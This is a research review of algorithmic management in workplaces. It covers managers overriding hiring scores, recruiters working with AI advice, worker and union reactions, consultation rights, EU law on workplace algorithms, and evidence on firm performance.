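In the OECD's survey, 60% of managers who use algorithmic tools said their decisions had improved. According to the OECD, they had more information and autonomy and decided faster. But *Algorithmic management in the workplace* also reports that 64% of users had at least one concern. The most common were unclear accountability when a decision is wrong (28%), difficulty following the tool's logic (27%) and inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health (27%). Since 60% and 64% add up to 124%, at least 24% of users reported both better decisions and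 a concern.

American managers commonly thought the tools made decisions less biased, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no change or more bias. American managers were also the most likely to have concerns, perhaps because firms in the United States use more of these tools.

We can't tell from these answers whether decisions improved. A manager who hires the applicant with the best score never finds out how her own favourite would have done. She may also mistake a faster decision for a better one, or defend a tool she helped choose. The survey covers everything from shift planning to performance targets, so a manager who reports better decisions may be thinking of shifts rather than hiring. Professionals can also underrate a tool, as most of the recruiters in the Philippines did when they expected the AI's interviews to be worse than their own.

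### A job test at 15 firms

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, measured how hiring changed when managers received applicants' test results. The company that sold the test provided the data but did not let them name the job. The job resembled data entry, call-centre work or the grading of standardised tests, and employees did it individually. Applicants answered online questions about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in various work situations. An algorithm then rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged HR managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

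Hoffman and colleagues used the test's staggered roll-out across each firm's locations to compare nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of whom started after testing began. With the test, hires stayed just over 25% longer, an estimate that allows for people who had not yet left when the data ended. Among those who had left, the gain was about 14%, close to the 12% that Autor and Scarborough found at the retail chain. The share of hires still employed rose by 6 percentage points at six months and by 7.5 points at one year.

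This is good evidence that managers hire better with a score than without one, if better means that people stay longer. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because firms that buy a test are probably those that expect to benefit from it.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at how often managers overrode the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over a green or yellow one. Since some groups of applicants offer more opportunities for this than others, they divided by the maximum:

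exception rate = exceptions made ÷ exceptions possible

Suppose ten green, five yellow and five red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. She has made seven exceptions, because she passed over seven greens to hire the yellow. The maximum is 60, because if she had hired four reds, she would have passed over 15 better-rated applicants for each. Her exception rate is therefore 7 ÷ 60, or about 12%. The average across the firms was 22%.

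Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location with similar applicants and found that an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% shorter. The test also lengthened stays less at locations that followed it less closely. Their estimates imply an increase of about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but only 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

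### Bias or private information?

A manager may hire a yellow applicant because the interview revealed a strength the test had missed, or because they support the same football team. The firm sees the same override either way. Hoffman and colleagues separate the two explanations with a mathematical model in which a manager values each applicant like this:

manager's payoff = (1 − k) × a + k × b

Here a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else that appeals to the manager, and k is her bias, from 0 to 1. She knows b but gets only an imperfect impression of a. An unbiased manager (k = 0) overrides the test only when her impression is strong enough to outweigh it. If all managers were unbiased, those with the best information would make the most exceptions and also the best hires. Bias also leads to more exceptions, but to worse hires. Hires had shorter stays under managers who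 made many exceptions, which suggests that bias was behind at least some of those exceptions.

"Bias" in this model includes honest mistakes, such as trusting an interview too much. A manager should adjust her impression for how reliable her interviews are:

expected stay = average for the colour + r × (impression − average for the colour)

The reliability r runs from 0 for a worthless interview to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose that greens stay 120 days on average and yellows 108, which is roughly what happened at these firms. After interviewing a yellow applicant, the manager expects him to stay 138 days. If r is 0.25, the best estimate is 108 + 0.25 × 30 = 115.5 days, so a typical green is the better choice. If r is 0.5, the estimate is 123 days and she should hire the yellow. A manager who thinks her interviews are twice as reliable as they are will make too many exceptions, even if she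 is only trying to hire the people who will stay longest.

Hoffman and colleagues also checked individual exceptions by following applicants whom a manager had passed over but who started work in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. They found no link between the delay and the quality of the worker, which weakens the objection that people still available a month later may stay longer in any job because they have few other options.

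The data on output per hour, which cover about a quarter of hires, don't suggest that managers who made more exceptions got faster workers in exchange for shorter stays, a trade they might reasonably have accepted. Workers hired by managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, against an average of 8.4. That difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.08 tasks.

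The data don't record job offers, which is their biggest gap. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow applicant would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. Hoffman and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely.

Managers were not randomly given different amounts of freedom, so those who overrode often may have differed in ways the data don't capture. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, a theoretical paper from 2024, points out that it is generally difficult to separate people's biases from their private information. The study by Hoffman and colleagues also doesn't show that firms should ban overrides. Managers who rarely override may have good reasons when they do, and a ban could demoralise them.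 Hoffman and colleagues mention capping the number of exceptions as a compromise, and later theoretical work by Frankel found such a cap to be the best policy under some conditions.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A more accurate tool may not improve decisions if managers misuse good advice. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 freelance recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters to judge only mathematical ability, so the test results showed which decisions were right. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

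Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. For each system, the table shows the average for recruiters without AI plus the system's estimated effect.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
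| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Correct decisions if they had copied the AI | | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the weaker AI than with the 85% accurate one, because good advice made them less attentive. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The conclusion depends on a second measure, which also accounts for recruiters' confidence in each decision. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored higher on that measure, but the difference was only borderline significant.

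In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the 85% accurate AI got slightly more decisions right than those without AI, although that difference too could be due to chance. The figures therefore don't support the account of the study in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

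The theory behind the title is that a recruiter examines an application properly only when the AI leaves enough doubt. If C is the cost of making the effort, she does so when

C ≤ probability that the candidate is good ≤ 1 − C

When C is 0.1, she relies on the AI whenever it makes her at least 90% sure either way. A more accurate AI makes her sure more often, so she checks less and misses more of its remaining mistakes.

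This can explain why recruiters spent less time with the better AI than with the weaker one, but not why they scored ten percentage points below the better AI. A recruiter who copied its every recommendation would have been right 85% of the time, so these recruiters must have overruled a lot of good advice. Even those who had been told that their AI was almost always correct made the wrong decision in about 15% of cases. Experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than inexperienced ones did (11 percentage points against 17), probably because they were more willing to trust their own judgement.

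### When people with AI beat both

Other kinds of work show the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of those without it. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

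The outcome of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for different tasks and found both patterns.

| Correct answers | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
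|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who can barely spot fake reviews, for example, also can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. This is consistent with the results for recruiters, who were right 72% of the time alone and couldn't improve on an AI that was right 85% of the time.

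Losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as deciding whom to hire. In creative tasks such as writing, people and AI together did 0.19 standard deviations better than either alone, though this gain could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no clear difference.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled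 different parts of the task, but those experiments differed in other ways too, so dividing the task may not be the cause.

The results behind these averages vary greatly between studies, and tasks such as identifying birds are very different from choosing a colleague. An employer may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge of hiring or dismissals. It then matters more that advice improves the manager's decisions than that the software might do better alone.

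### Advice from language models

The most direct test of language-model advice in hiring is the first experiment by Aka and colleagues. Recruiters who saw reports from AI interviews shortlisted candidates who were more likely to pass a later human interview. All recruiters had a score based on each candidate's CV, but many candidates scored close to the maximum, so the score was little help in identifying the best. Among finalists who scored below the maximum, 62% of those chosen with the report had at least mid-level ratings on all the technical skills, compared with 32% of those chosen without it. The hiring manager then passed skilled candidates at about the same rate whether or not their recruiter had seen the report, so the report seems to have worked by getting more skilled people onto the shortlist.

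This advice may have helped because it gave recruiters new information, whereas a CV score mostly summarises a document they already have. But the experiment was small. It also had no group in which the AI picked the shortlist alone, so it can't show whether the recruiters' judgement added anything to the ratings.

Some language models have given hiring advice that managers could not use. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) had nine models act as HR managers and assess completed questionnaires. None rejected any candidate, and two, including GPT-5-chat, gave everyone the same top rating. Newer models may distinguish better between candidates, and an employer can easily check by asking for advice on past applicants it knows to be unsuitable.

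The way people use a model also matters. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people solved 16 to 24 percentage points more problems when they could work through them with an AI, and improved even on problems the AI couldn't solve alone. In a separate dataset where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. The study is not about staffing, but most screening tools give this kind of one-way advice. A manager who could ask why an applicant scored badly, or point out a fact the model had missed, might catch more of its mistakes.

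### When an override is worth making

An override is most likely to help when the manager has relevant information that the model lacks. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) cites research by van Donselaar and others in which shop managers improved on an automatic ordering system by using information it didn't have. The managers at Peru's environmental agency, who assigned cases better than an algorithm did, may have had a similar advantage. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found suggestive evidence that students did better when college advisers used their own judgement alongside an algorithm, because the advisers could ask them about things that weren't in the data.

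Managers who know the business can still make decisions worse by overriding an algorithm. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where letting merchants override demand forecasts did harm on average. A recruiter who overrides a score after rereading the same CV probably has no new information. Overrides can also be unfair even when the scores are fair. *Discretion in the Loop* reports that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black.

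Managers also need feedback on their past decisions. The HR managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover that the people they hired as exceptions left early. Even a manager who works with her hires every day never sees how the people she rejected would have done. A firm can provide some of this feedback by recording the reason for each override at the time and later comparing those hires with people who had the recommended scores. Many firms that use hiring software already have the data for this comparison.

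Finally, a manager needs time to review each case. In Aka and colleagues' first experiment, no recruiter had more than 266 candidates, few enough to consider each one. In their second, the recruiter received thousands of applications and looked mainly at people who had completed and passed the AI interview. Only 287 of the 25,536 applicants assigned to that process had passed. The recruiter could choose any of the others, but had no realistic chance of finding the good ones.

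Managers can save time by reviewing only the cases where the model is unsure. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) shows mathematically that withholding the recommendation in close cases can improve decisions, if people are otherwise reluctant to go against it. Managers then have to judge for themselves the cases where the recommendation is least useful. An employer could test this in practice by hiding borderline scores from a random half of its recruiters and comparing how long each group's hires stay.

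## How do workers and unions respond?

People tend to trust decisions about hiring and staff less when an algorithm makes them, although most of the evidence comes from studies that ask people to imagine such a decision. In real workplaces, algorithmic management is associated with more stress and less autonomy. In a survey of Nordic union members, those with a say over the technology reported no loss of autonomy or trust, but they still reported more stress. Unions and works councils can sometimes win workers a say over the technology, but few collective agreements mention AI so far.

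### Reactions to an algorithm's decision

*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest summary of individual reactions. It pooled 365 results from 73 samples with 24,578 people. The studies compared how people reacted to a decision when an algorithm made it and when a human did.

| Reaction | Average correlation with algorithmic decisions | Margin of error |
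|---|---|---|
| Overall justice | −0.17 | −0.23 to −0.10 |
| Justice of personal treatment and explanations | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.11 |
| Fairness | −0.13 | −0.21 to −0.05 |
| Trust | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 |
| Attractiveness of the employer | −0.16 | −0.22 to −0.11 |
| Intention to pursue the job | −0.12 | −0.20 to −0.04 |
| Negative feelings, such as unease | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |

If half of a group faced an algorithm, a correlation of −0.20 would mean that about 66% of the other half trusted the decision more than the average person facing the algorithm did. The effects on fairness and intention to pursue the job are smaller. Moritz and colleagues count turnover intention among the reactions that algorithms may affect but give no separate result for it, so their analysis doesn't show whether employees think more about quitting when software makes decisions about them.

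Only three of the 53 studies were field experiments. In the others, participants typically read a scenario, such as a job application, and the researchers varied who had made the decision. Participants lose nothing from an imagined rejection, and a short scenario probably makes the algorithm more noticeable than it would be in a real application. Among applicants for real jobs in the Philippines, those interviewed by AI were about as willing to recommend the firm as those interviewed by a recruiter, though a human made every decision.

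A human role seems to matter. People reacted clearly worse when software made the decision alone (−0.16), but when it only supported a human decision, the effect was small and could be due to chance (−0.04). People also minded the algorithm more when they had to accept its decision than when they worked with it. However, reactions to the employer were about as negative when software advised (−0.16) as when it decided (−0.13). These reactions also differed between countries. On average, they were clearly negative in Germany and the United States but not in India.

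Employees may object to an algorithm's decisions because of what it leaves out. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, Eurofound's literature review, describes laboratory and field experiments by Newman and others in which employees considered promotion and layoff decisions less fair when an algorithm made them. They thought the algorithm reduced people to numbers and ignored their circumstances. They also felt less committed to the organisation when an algorithm made the decisions.

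### Would a more accurate system be enough?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether applicants will accept hiring software once it makes few mistakes. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose, eight times each, which of two imaginary hiring systems they would rather be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied six features of each system, including how often it wrongly rejected qualified applicants.

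| Change to the system | Change in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request (appeal) | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 points |
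| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 points |

Applicants valued having a human in charge about as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They may expect a human to catch mistakes, or they may think people deserve a human decision. To distinguish between these explanations, Wang and colleagues checked whether applicants valued protections such as the appeal more when the system made more mistakes.

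The value applicants placed on being able to appeal averaged 15.6 points and hardly changed between error rates of 10% and 30%. The experiment ruled out a change of more than 3 points. A qualified applicant would need an appeal three times as often at the higher rate, so if applicants valued appeals only for reversing mistakes, and that value rose in proportion to need, it would have gone from about 8 points to 23. Human evaluation and a bias audit also kept roughly the same value, while the value of a human decision-maker, if anything, fell slightly at the highest error rate.

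Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect. But applicants may also have doubted that an error-prone employer would run a good appeal, which would cancel out their greater need for one. Or they may not have thought through how often they would use it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Applicants also gave up nothing for the protections it offered, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail.

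Applicants also preferred a human who decides after getting the AI's suggestions to one who decides after the AI has screened applicants, but only by 3 points. In the second system, nobody sees the applications that the AI rejects, so an employer could satisfy most applicants' wish for a human decision while leaving some applications unread by any human.

Employers also can't take a steady flow of applications as approval of AI hiring, because people who need work can't always act on their objections. About 8% of the job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it.

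### Employees and platform workers

Much of the early research on algorithmic management was about platform workers, who get jobs through apps such as Uber. On these platforms, software may assign each job, track it and set its price with hardly any human involvement. Employees in shops and warehouses usually still have a manager, an employment contract and some legal protection, so findings about platform workers don't necessarily apply to them.

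The Eurofound review cites an earlier review of platform workers by Vignola and others, which mainly covers food and grocery delivery. That earlier review links algorithmic management to stress, poor mental health and greater risks at work, especially for immigrants and people on low wages. But low, unpredictable pay may also contribute to couriers' stress, so algorithmic management may not be responsible for all of these problems.

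A survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that employees who received automated instructions and ratings had slightly less autonomy and flexibility. Workers whose movements were tracked and whose tasks or schedules were assigned by software fared worse. They reported more stress, and on average had lower pay and shorter job tenure. They make up about 7% of workers in the EU, mostly in transport, logistics and mining. These differences could partly reflect the kinds of jobs in which employers use such software.

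*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a newer Eurofound study that links algorithmic monitoring to exhaustion and conflict between work and family. Call-centre studies also link scripted conversations and intensive monitoring to higher quit rates. These studies are consistent with the small rise in stress that the monitoring meta-analyses found, but most can't show that software caused the harm.

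Software can also make work calmer. Case studies in French emergency departments found that systems that predict patient surges helped to organise the workload and reduced pressure on staff. Nurses have more reason to welcome a forecast that brings in extra colleagues than warehouse workers have to welcome one that raises their targets.

### "Tricks" in the warehouse

Surveys reveal little about what workers do when they dislike a system, so Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers, following their online communities and interviewing 16 workers. Amazon's tracking system combines productivity targets with handheld devices and barcodes on products and workers' badges. Its records did not always match the work people had done, and someone then had to sort out the difference.

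Workers developed what they called "tricks". They picked easier tasks, coordinated with colleagues to avoid warnings about time off task, or stretched their breaks by using the gaps between scans. Some printed barcodes and scanned those instead of fetching the items. According to the Eurofound review, the tricks gave workers some relief but also partly served the company by helping to keep productivity high.

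Cheon and Erickson compare this to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers made a game of beating their quotas. The game relieved their boredom but also led them to produce more for their employer. A worker who enjoys outwitting the scanner may likewise be both resisting the system and cooperating with it.

The tricks also make the evidence on productivity less reliable. If a worker scans a printed barcode, the company records a pick that never happened, so close observation gives management a false picture, as it did at the Chinese phone factory. The 16 interviews can't show how common such tricks are, but an employer that judges its software only by scan rates should also count parcels.

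Some workers do not find warehouse work oppressive. Vallas and Kronberg, whose research the Eurofound review also covers, combined a survey of 700 American Amazon employees with 46 interviews. They found that automated monitoring and discipline reduced workers' discretion. But Amazon recruits many people who have had only insecure work, and for some of them the job meant stability.

### How software shifts bargaining power

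A union can't easily challenge a work target if it doesn't know how the employer set it. When a supervisor sets the pace by eye, her team knows roughly as much about the job as she does. But tracking software can give the employer a minute-by-minute record of everyone's work, while workers may not know what it records or how it calculates their scores. In Holubová's survey of European trade union members, 32% did not know that their workplace used algorithmic technology.

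Software can also make experienced workers easier to replace. At an Amazon warehouse in Italy, Delfanti found that the company had built workers' knowledge of the stock into its algorithms. If a newcomer can follow the scanner to the right shelf, an experienced picker who threatens to leave has less bargaining power. Scheduling can also weaken workers' position. Swedish shop workers described having to "chase hours", and people who need extra shifts have good reason not to complain.

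An agreement on one use of data may not last, because employers can find new uses for records they already have. For example, a firm might collect login times for payroll and later use them to rank staff. Public rankings can lead colleagues to compete with each other, which makes it harder for them to act together.

Many employers buy standard software that they can't fully explain or adapt, so a union may be negotiating with a manager who can't change the feature it objects to. But the software's detailed records could help a union show that a target leaves no time for breaks, if the employer had to share them.

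### What works councils can change

German works councils have a right of co-determination over technology that monitors staff, so an employer needs its council's agreement. The council can therefore set conditions before the employer installs the software, such as banning its use for discipline or limiting how long the firm keeps the data. It can also bring in outside experts when the employer wants to use AI. Dutch employers must consult their works councils about new technology, and the councils can appeal against decisions. French employers must inform and consult employee representatives about recruitment software and automated personnel management. Spanish employers must disclose the parameters and logic of algorithms that affect working conditions.

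The OECD tested consultation in a laboratory experiment with workers, managers and works council members from three German manufacturers. Aloisi and De Stefano write that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. The Eurofound review describes a more modest result: structured discussion helped participants agree on design features that could do both. The participants found it hardest to agree on features that affect workers' autonomy. The experiment is good evidence that the two sides can find compromises, but it doesn't show how those compromises would affect a factory's output.

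Consultation is also associated with better results in real firms. In an OECD survey of finance and manufacturing, employers who had consulted workers or their representatives were more likely to report that AI had improved performance and working conditions. Among firms that consulted, 60% to 65% said the consultation had led to a concrete outcome, such as new guidelines or a collective agreement. But only 43% of employers in finance and 45% in manufacturing had consulted. Other differences could explain their better results, since these firms may have been better managed, and some may have consulted because they expected little opposition.

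### Do workers with a say fare better?

Comparisons between workplaces suggest that strong unions and works councils can help workers keep discretion over their work. Dörflinger and others studied four warehouses of one logistics company in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. All used the same management system, which tracked goods and measured individual performance in real time. It sharply limited workers' discretion except at the sites where unions or works councils were strong. Neither the company nor the system can easily explain this difference, since both were the same at every site, but the sites differed in many other ways that might.

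The EU's workplace safety agency compared a Belgian and an Italian car company that both used software to assign tasks and monitor performance. The Belgian company introduced the software from the top down, and work there was intense and stressful. The Italian company involved workers in shaping the system, and its staff had more autonomy and learned more skills. However, the Belgian company also had high turnover and many temporary staff, so worker involvement may explain only part of the difference.

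The Eurofound review reports a much larger source, a survey by Jensen and others of 6,769 union members in the Nordic countries. The survey measured how workers' exposure to algorithmic management related to their experience of work, and whether that relationship depended on how much influence employees had over decisions. In the table, a negative number means that workers more exposed to algorithmic management reported less of the thing measured.

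| Outcome | High employee influence | Little employee influence | High transparency | Little transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Workload | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Job insecurity | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Autonomy | 0.06 | −0.25 | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| Trust | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| Satisfaction and motivation | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.14 |

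Where employees had a lot of influence, the losses of autonomy, trust and satisfaction disappeared, and the links with workload and stress were about half as strong. Job insecurity was no better. Transparency helped less than influence did on most measures. Workers with influence may get a target changed that they would otherwise have to meet, even if they knew exactly how the software set it.

These answers come from one survey, and workers who like their employer may rate it highly on both influence and trust. All respondents were union members, so the survey can't show how they compare with workers without a union.

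Doellgast and O'Brady's research on 1,894 call-centre workers has the same limitation, because unions represented all of them. Workers who considered their union effective reported less burnout. In interviews, the researchers learned that unions had changed the monitoring by negotiating rules, taking complaints to arbitration and running informal campaigns. These efforts pushed employers to use performance data for training instead of punishment. This is a plausible explanation for the lower burnout, but workers who are already burnt out may also judge their union more harshly.

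### Agreements and disputes

European employers' organisations and trade unions signed a framework agreement on digitalisation in 2020. They agreed that humans should stay in control of AI and that employers should be transparent when they use it in HR decisions, and they included safeguards against intrusive surveillance. Follow-up work in individual countries and industries has mainly dealt with digital skills and with when staff may disconnect from work. There has been less progress on human control and surveillance.

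A national agreement in Norway for 2022 to 2025 recognised a new kind of union representative who specialises in data, so that somebody on the workers' side can examine the software. Lloyd and Payne compared banks in Norway and Britain and found that Norwegian unions had been more successful in negotiating limits on digital monitoring. In Québec's aluminium industry, where unions are strong, Dupuis found that collective agreements did not stop monitoring from increasing. But workers kept their influence over who does which task, and the new technology sometimes gave them more skilled work.

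Collective agreements that cover AI are rare. In France, about 240 of the nearly 285,000 company agreements signed between 2017 and 2024 mention AI, or fewer than one in 1,000. In a 2023 survey of 148 European union representatives, about 20% said their agreements contained provisions on AI. The Eurofound review also reports that 42% of service-sector unions were negotiating over AI, so the number of agreements may grow.

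Some disputes go to a public authority instead of a union. Wang and colleagues mention that iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle an American age-discrimination claim over the automatic rejection of applicants. Rejected applicants have no workplace where they can organise, so they depend more on regulators and courts than employees do. New York City tries to protect them by requiring a bias audit of certain hiring tools, the safeguard that job seekers in the experiment valued least. Employers there must also tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but they don't have to provide one.

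### What employers and unions want

BusinessEurope, which represents European employers, expects algorithmic management to improve productivity and decisions if firms design and govern it properly. It supports training, explainable systems and discussions with worker representatives. But it argues that EU law already protects workers and that more binding rules could hold back innovation.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants a separate EU directive on algorithms in the workplace. Under its proposal, employers would have to explain their systems in plain language and involve unions in assessing the risks, and worker representatives could call in their own experts. Members of the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU, were divided over new legislation in 2025. The committee's opinion supported it, but a counter-opinion setting out objections won more than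 a quarter of the votes.

Employers and unions both say they favour transparency and dialogue, but they disagree over who decides when dialogue fails. Aloisi and De Stefano, who argue for collective bargaining, say that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence. The Nordic results offer some support for this view, since worker influence was associated with better outcomes than transparency alone. Employers can reply that bargaining takes time and that nobody has measured the cost of delay.

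Many employers also have doubts about the technology. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey of small and medium-sized companies in the EU, in which nearly half of the employers distrusted AI for staffing decisions. In the same survey, 42% of the companies already used AI or algorithmic management.

### What EU law requires

No single EU law covers all algorithmic management. An employer has to combine several, which differ in whom they protect and when they apply.

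| Law | Whom it protects | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone whose personal data an employer uses | Tell people about data collection and automated decisions; restrict decisions made by software alone | Applies |
| Directives on consultation (2002) and on health and safety (1989) | Employees | Consult on major changes at work and on new technology that affects safety | Apply through national laws |
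| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | Explain automated systems; offer human review of important decisions | Deadline for national laws was 2 December |
| AI Act | Applicants and workers subject to "high-risk" AI | Tell workers and their representatives before using it; ensure human oversight | Being phased in |
| Quality Jobs Act | Workers in general | Planned chapter on algorithmic management | Not yet law |

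The Platform Work Directive also lets workers contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A courier in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for these rights. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still urging governments to pass the necessary laws (*EU*, 2026).

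The AI Act treats many systems for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk. The duties for these systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Employers should check the current timetable to see whether the duties apply yet. The Act doesn't cover software that falls outside its definition of AI, such as a simple rule that cuts the hours of anyone below a target.

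The GDPR covers an algorithmic management rule if the rule uses personal data, but it is mainly a privacy law, so an employer can handle data lawfully and still set an unreasonable target. The right to object to decisions made by software alone helps workers less when a manager approves every recommendation without looking at it. According to the Eurofound review, some scholars think stricter enforcement of the GDPR would solve many of the problems with algorithmic management.

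The Quality Jobs Act is meant to fill some of these gaps for ordinary employees. Unions were asking the Commission to rework it before its publication, due on 15 December, according to *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a report by the Slovak news site Teraz.sk. After publication, the European Parliament and national governments have to agree on the act before it can become law.

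No published study seems to have measured how these duties affect workers' stress, trust or pay. The surveys on consultation come closest, but they compare firms that consulted with firms that didn't, regardless of what the law required. If some countries implement the Platform Work Directive later than others, researchers could get better evidence by comparing couriers for the same app on both sides of a border, before and after the rules change. They would need to collect the first round of data soon.

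### Can AI collect workers' suggestions?

Worker voice means the ways workers raise ideas and complaints and influence decisions. Workers can do this through unions or through their employers' surveys and meetings, and some employers now also use conversational software. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) proposes an experiment to test whether such software works, but there are no results yet.

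Researchers plan to randomly assign about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm to three groups. One group would have no structured way to give feedback, another would have surveys and a human coach, and the third would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent. The researchers would then track the consultants' performance ratings for three to six months.

Tamme and Levin expect performance to improve when employees speak up, because a firm may adopt a useful suggestion and because employees may feel better when somebody listens. An AI agent could collect more ideas and pass them on consistently. There is room for more, since only about 19% of the firm's current team surveys contain a written comment. But employees could feel less listened to if talking to a machine seems impersonal or like surveillance.

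The design has some weaknesses. The AI group has a conversation while the human group mostly fills in a survey, so the groups differ in format as well as listener. If the AI group makes more suggestions, a weekly conversation with a person might have produced just as many. Consultants also work in teams, so an idea from one could improve the work of colleagues in another group and hide part of the effect. The researchers could avoid this by assigning each team to a single group.

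The plan also links each consultant's answers to her performance ratings. The researchers need this link, but a consultant who knows about it may keep her most serious complaint to herself. An AI agent could be good at collecting ideas for faster work and still receive few complaints about unfair bosses.

Even a successful trial would provide little evidence about bargaining power. An employer can ignore complaints about a target, however many an AI agent passes on, but a German works council can withhold its agreement to the software that tracks the target.

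## Do firms that adopt these tools perform better?

No published study from 2024 to 2026 seems to show that using AI in HR improves a firm's financial results. The best evidence on older HR software comes from a sample of 189 firms, in which the software was linked to higher productivity, mainly where firms also had performance pay and HR analytics. Newer studies based on company accounts cover AI in general rather than AI in HR, and in surveys about HR analytics, the same manager may rate both the technology and the firm's performance. In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 workers, whether a turnover tool pays for itself depends mostly on how many resignations it prevents that managers would not have prevented without it.

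### Why a gain in one task may not reach the accounts

Software can make a task much cheaper without visibly changing a firm's results, because the task may be a small share of its costs:

saving for the firm = task's share of total costs × saving on the task

If recruitment is 1% of a firm's costs and software makes it 20% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.2%. If productivity growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard sample-size formula implies that a study would need about 88,000 adopters and as many non-adopters to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. A study that finds no effect in firms' accounts therefore doesn't show that the software failed to reduce recruitment costs.

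Tools that affect the whole workforce could improve firm performance more. If better hiring made all of a firm's staff 1% more productive, a study could detect the gain with about 3,500 firms in each group.

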